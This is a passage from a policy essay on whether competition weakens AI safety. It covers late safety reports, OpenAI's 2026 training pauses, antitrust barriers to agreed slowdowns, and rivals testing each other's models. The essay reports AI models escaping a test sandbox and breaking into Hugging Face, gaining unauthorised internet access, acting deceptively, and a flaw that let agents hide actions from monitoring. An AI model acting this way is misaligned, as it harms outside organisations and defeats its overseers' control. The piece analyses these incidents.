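OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) confirms part of this account. It says the company had built automated tests to keep up with a "faster cadence" of improvements. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after the reports of shortened reviews. A company that releases a model every two months can't test each one for six months unless the tests overlap. It may not need to if each model differs only slightly from one it has already tested. But rivalry is presumably one reason for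 the faster releases, so the need for quicker tests doesn't rule out competition as a cause.

The evidence on late reports is firmer, since anyone can check the dates:

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | About three weeks later | The first version was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | No separate report | It wasn't a frontier model |
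| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge, according to TIME. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Its report on its tests came late, so outsiders couldn't examine the results while the launch was news, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped any tests.

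The clearest admission of a gap is in OpenAI's August 2026 document, which says the company had not been monitoring all the training runs in which models could use tools and had concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. OpenAI doesn't blame competition for this, and monitoring every run is expensive even for a company without rivals.

### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI then did several things that would be unexpected if competition simply drove companies to weaken their safeguards. In July 2026, some of its models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On August 7, OpenAI decided that another model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

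On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also said monitoring was adding about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that, according to OpenAI, the measures weren't solely a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

The second pause followed another incident, in which a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It used the time to block internet access and to have teams of AI agents attack its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

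On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which is useful, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. The Wall Street Journal also reported increased deception, according to Reuters. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

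OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's stricter requirements slow releases. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. It gives no figure for the cost. The pause lasted 11 days and the next model arrived within weeks, so these decisions show that OpenAI would accept a short delay, but not what it would do if safety required a year.

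OpenAI's own tests are enough to explain why it shelved GPT-6.1. Customers leaving or complaining can't explain the decision, because the public had never used the model. Public reaction may still have made OpenAI take poor test results more seriously, since the earlier break-ins had drawn attention from regulators and politicians. OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, but it may not have chosen that date, because the Wall Street Journal had broken the story.

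Staff probably mattered too, because a company can replace a subscriber much more easily than a head of safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people in safety and ethics who had recently left, including Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if not for the August pause.

The flaw also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait. A business won't want an agent that breaks into other people's systems, and OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Customers and victims can recognise this flaw and trace it to the company, unlike flattery.

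OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, didn't join the pause. A few days before the August announcement, Anthropic said that it needn't pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In February it had made a different argument, warning of what would happen if one company paused while others carried on. Now another company was pausing, and Anthropic was among those carrying on. It had no need to stop if its safeguards were good enough, but customers had little means of checking whether they were.

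In an earlier example, from July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely delayed a model that anyone could download. Altman said it needed more safety tests because a company can't recall such a model once it is out. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek account of TechCrunch's reporting, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open model the same day. OpenAI also wanted its own model to be the best of its kind, so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

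### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

If each company fears that its rivals won't wait, they could all agree to wait, but US antitrust law makes that risky. A company may delay its own model for any reason, while competitors who agree to delay theirs are limiting what customers can buy, much as they would by agreeing to cut production.

Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed on a pause would be making a similar argument, though they could try to show that their agreement restricted a dangerous product rather than price competition.

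On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown". The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, because US courts don't usually infer one just because competitors say or do similar things. All the leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development, which is closer to joint action than separate interviews are, but signing it wasn't a promise to delay a product.

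The suit is a form of backlash against caution. Like the people who wanted GPT-4o back, these customers object to what a company might take away in the name of safety. Their complaint isn't frivolous, because if two companies secretly agreed to hold back better models for three months, someone paying $20 a month would spend $60 on an older product than competition would have provided.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. They may both be right, since the legal risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Companies can probably share a method for detecting deception without much risk, but agreeing not to train a larger model before June is far riskier.

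The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. The US antitrust agencies issued similar guidance in 2014, when they told companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. An exemption could protect deals that have little to do with safety, such as one that keeps out newcomers. Guidance avoids that risk, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue.

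Companies can instead ask governments to impose the same limits on everyone. US law generally allows competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would restrict their own industry. OpenAI has called for international standards partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. But a standard written to suit today's leading companies could burden smaller rivals.

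### Competing on safety

Companies can compete over whose product is safer without agreeing on anything. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one set of hallucination tests, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company let its main competitor describe its weaknesses in public. Both evidently thought they could gain by being open, or at least that it wouldn't hurt them much, even though rivals may prefer to keep quiet about a shared flaw, according to the theory of hidden costs.

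Rivals' employees can also offer criticism that customers couldn't. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic both objected publicly. xAI published a report the following month, though it may have been planning to do so anyway. The critics worked for xAI's competitors, but they also knew what a safety report should contain.

By August 2026, OpenAI was advertising its pause and Anthropic was defending its safeguards. Axios remarked that this reversed their usual roles. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause could guide how companies handle such concerns in future. If buyers or talented researchers favour the more careful company, rivalry gives both a reason to improve.

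This kind of competition works only to the extent that outsiders can check companies' claims. In 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified the fixes. Ordinary customers choosing between chatbots have far less access than these groups did.
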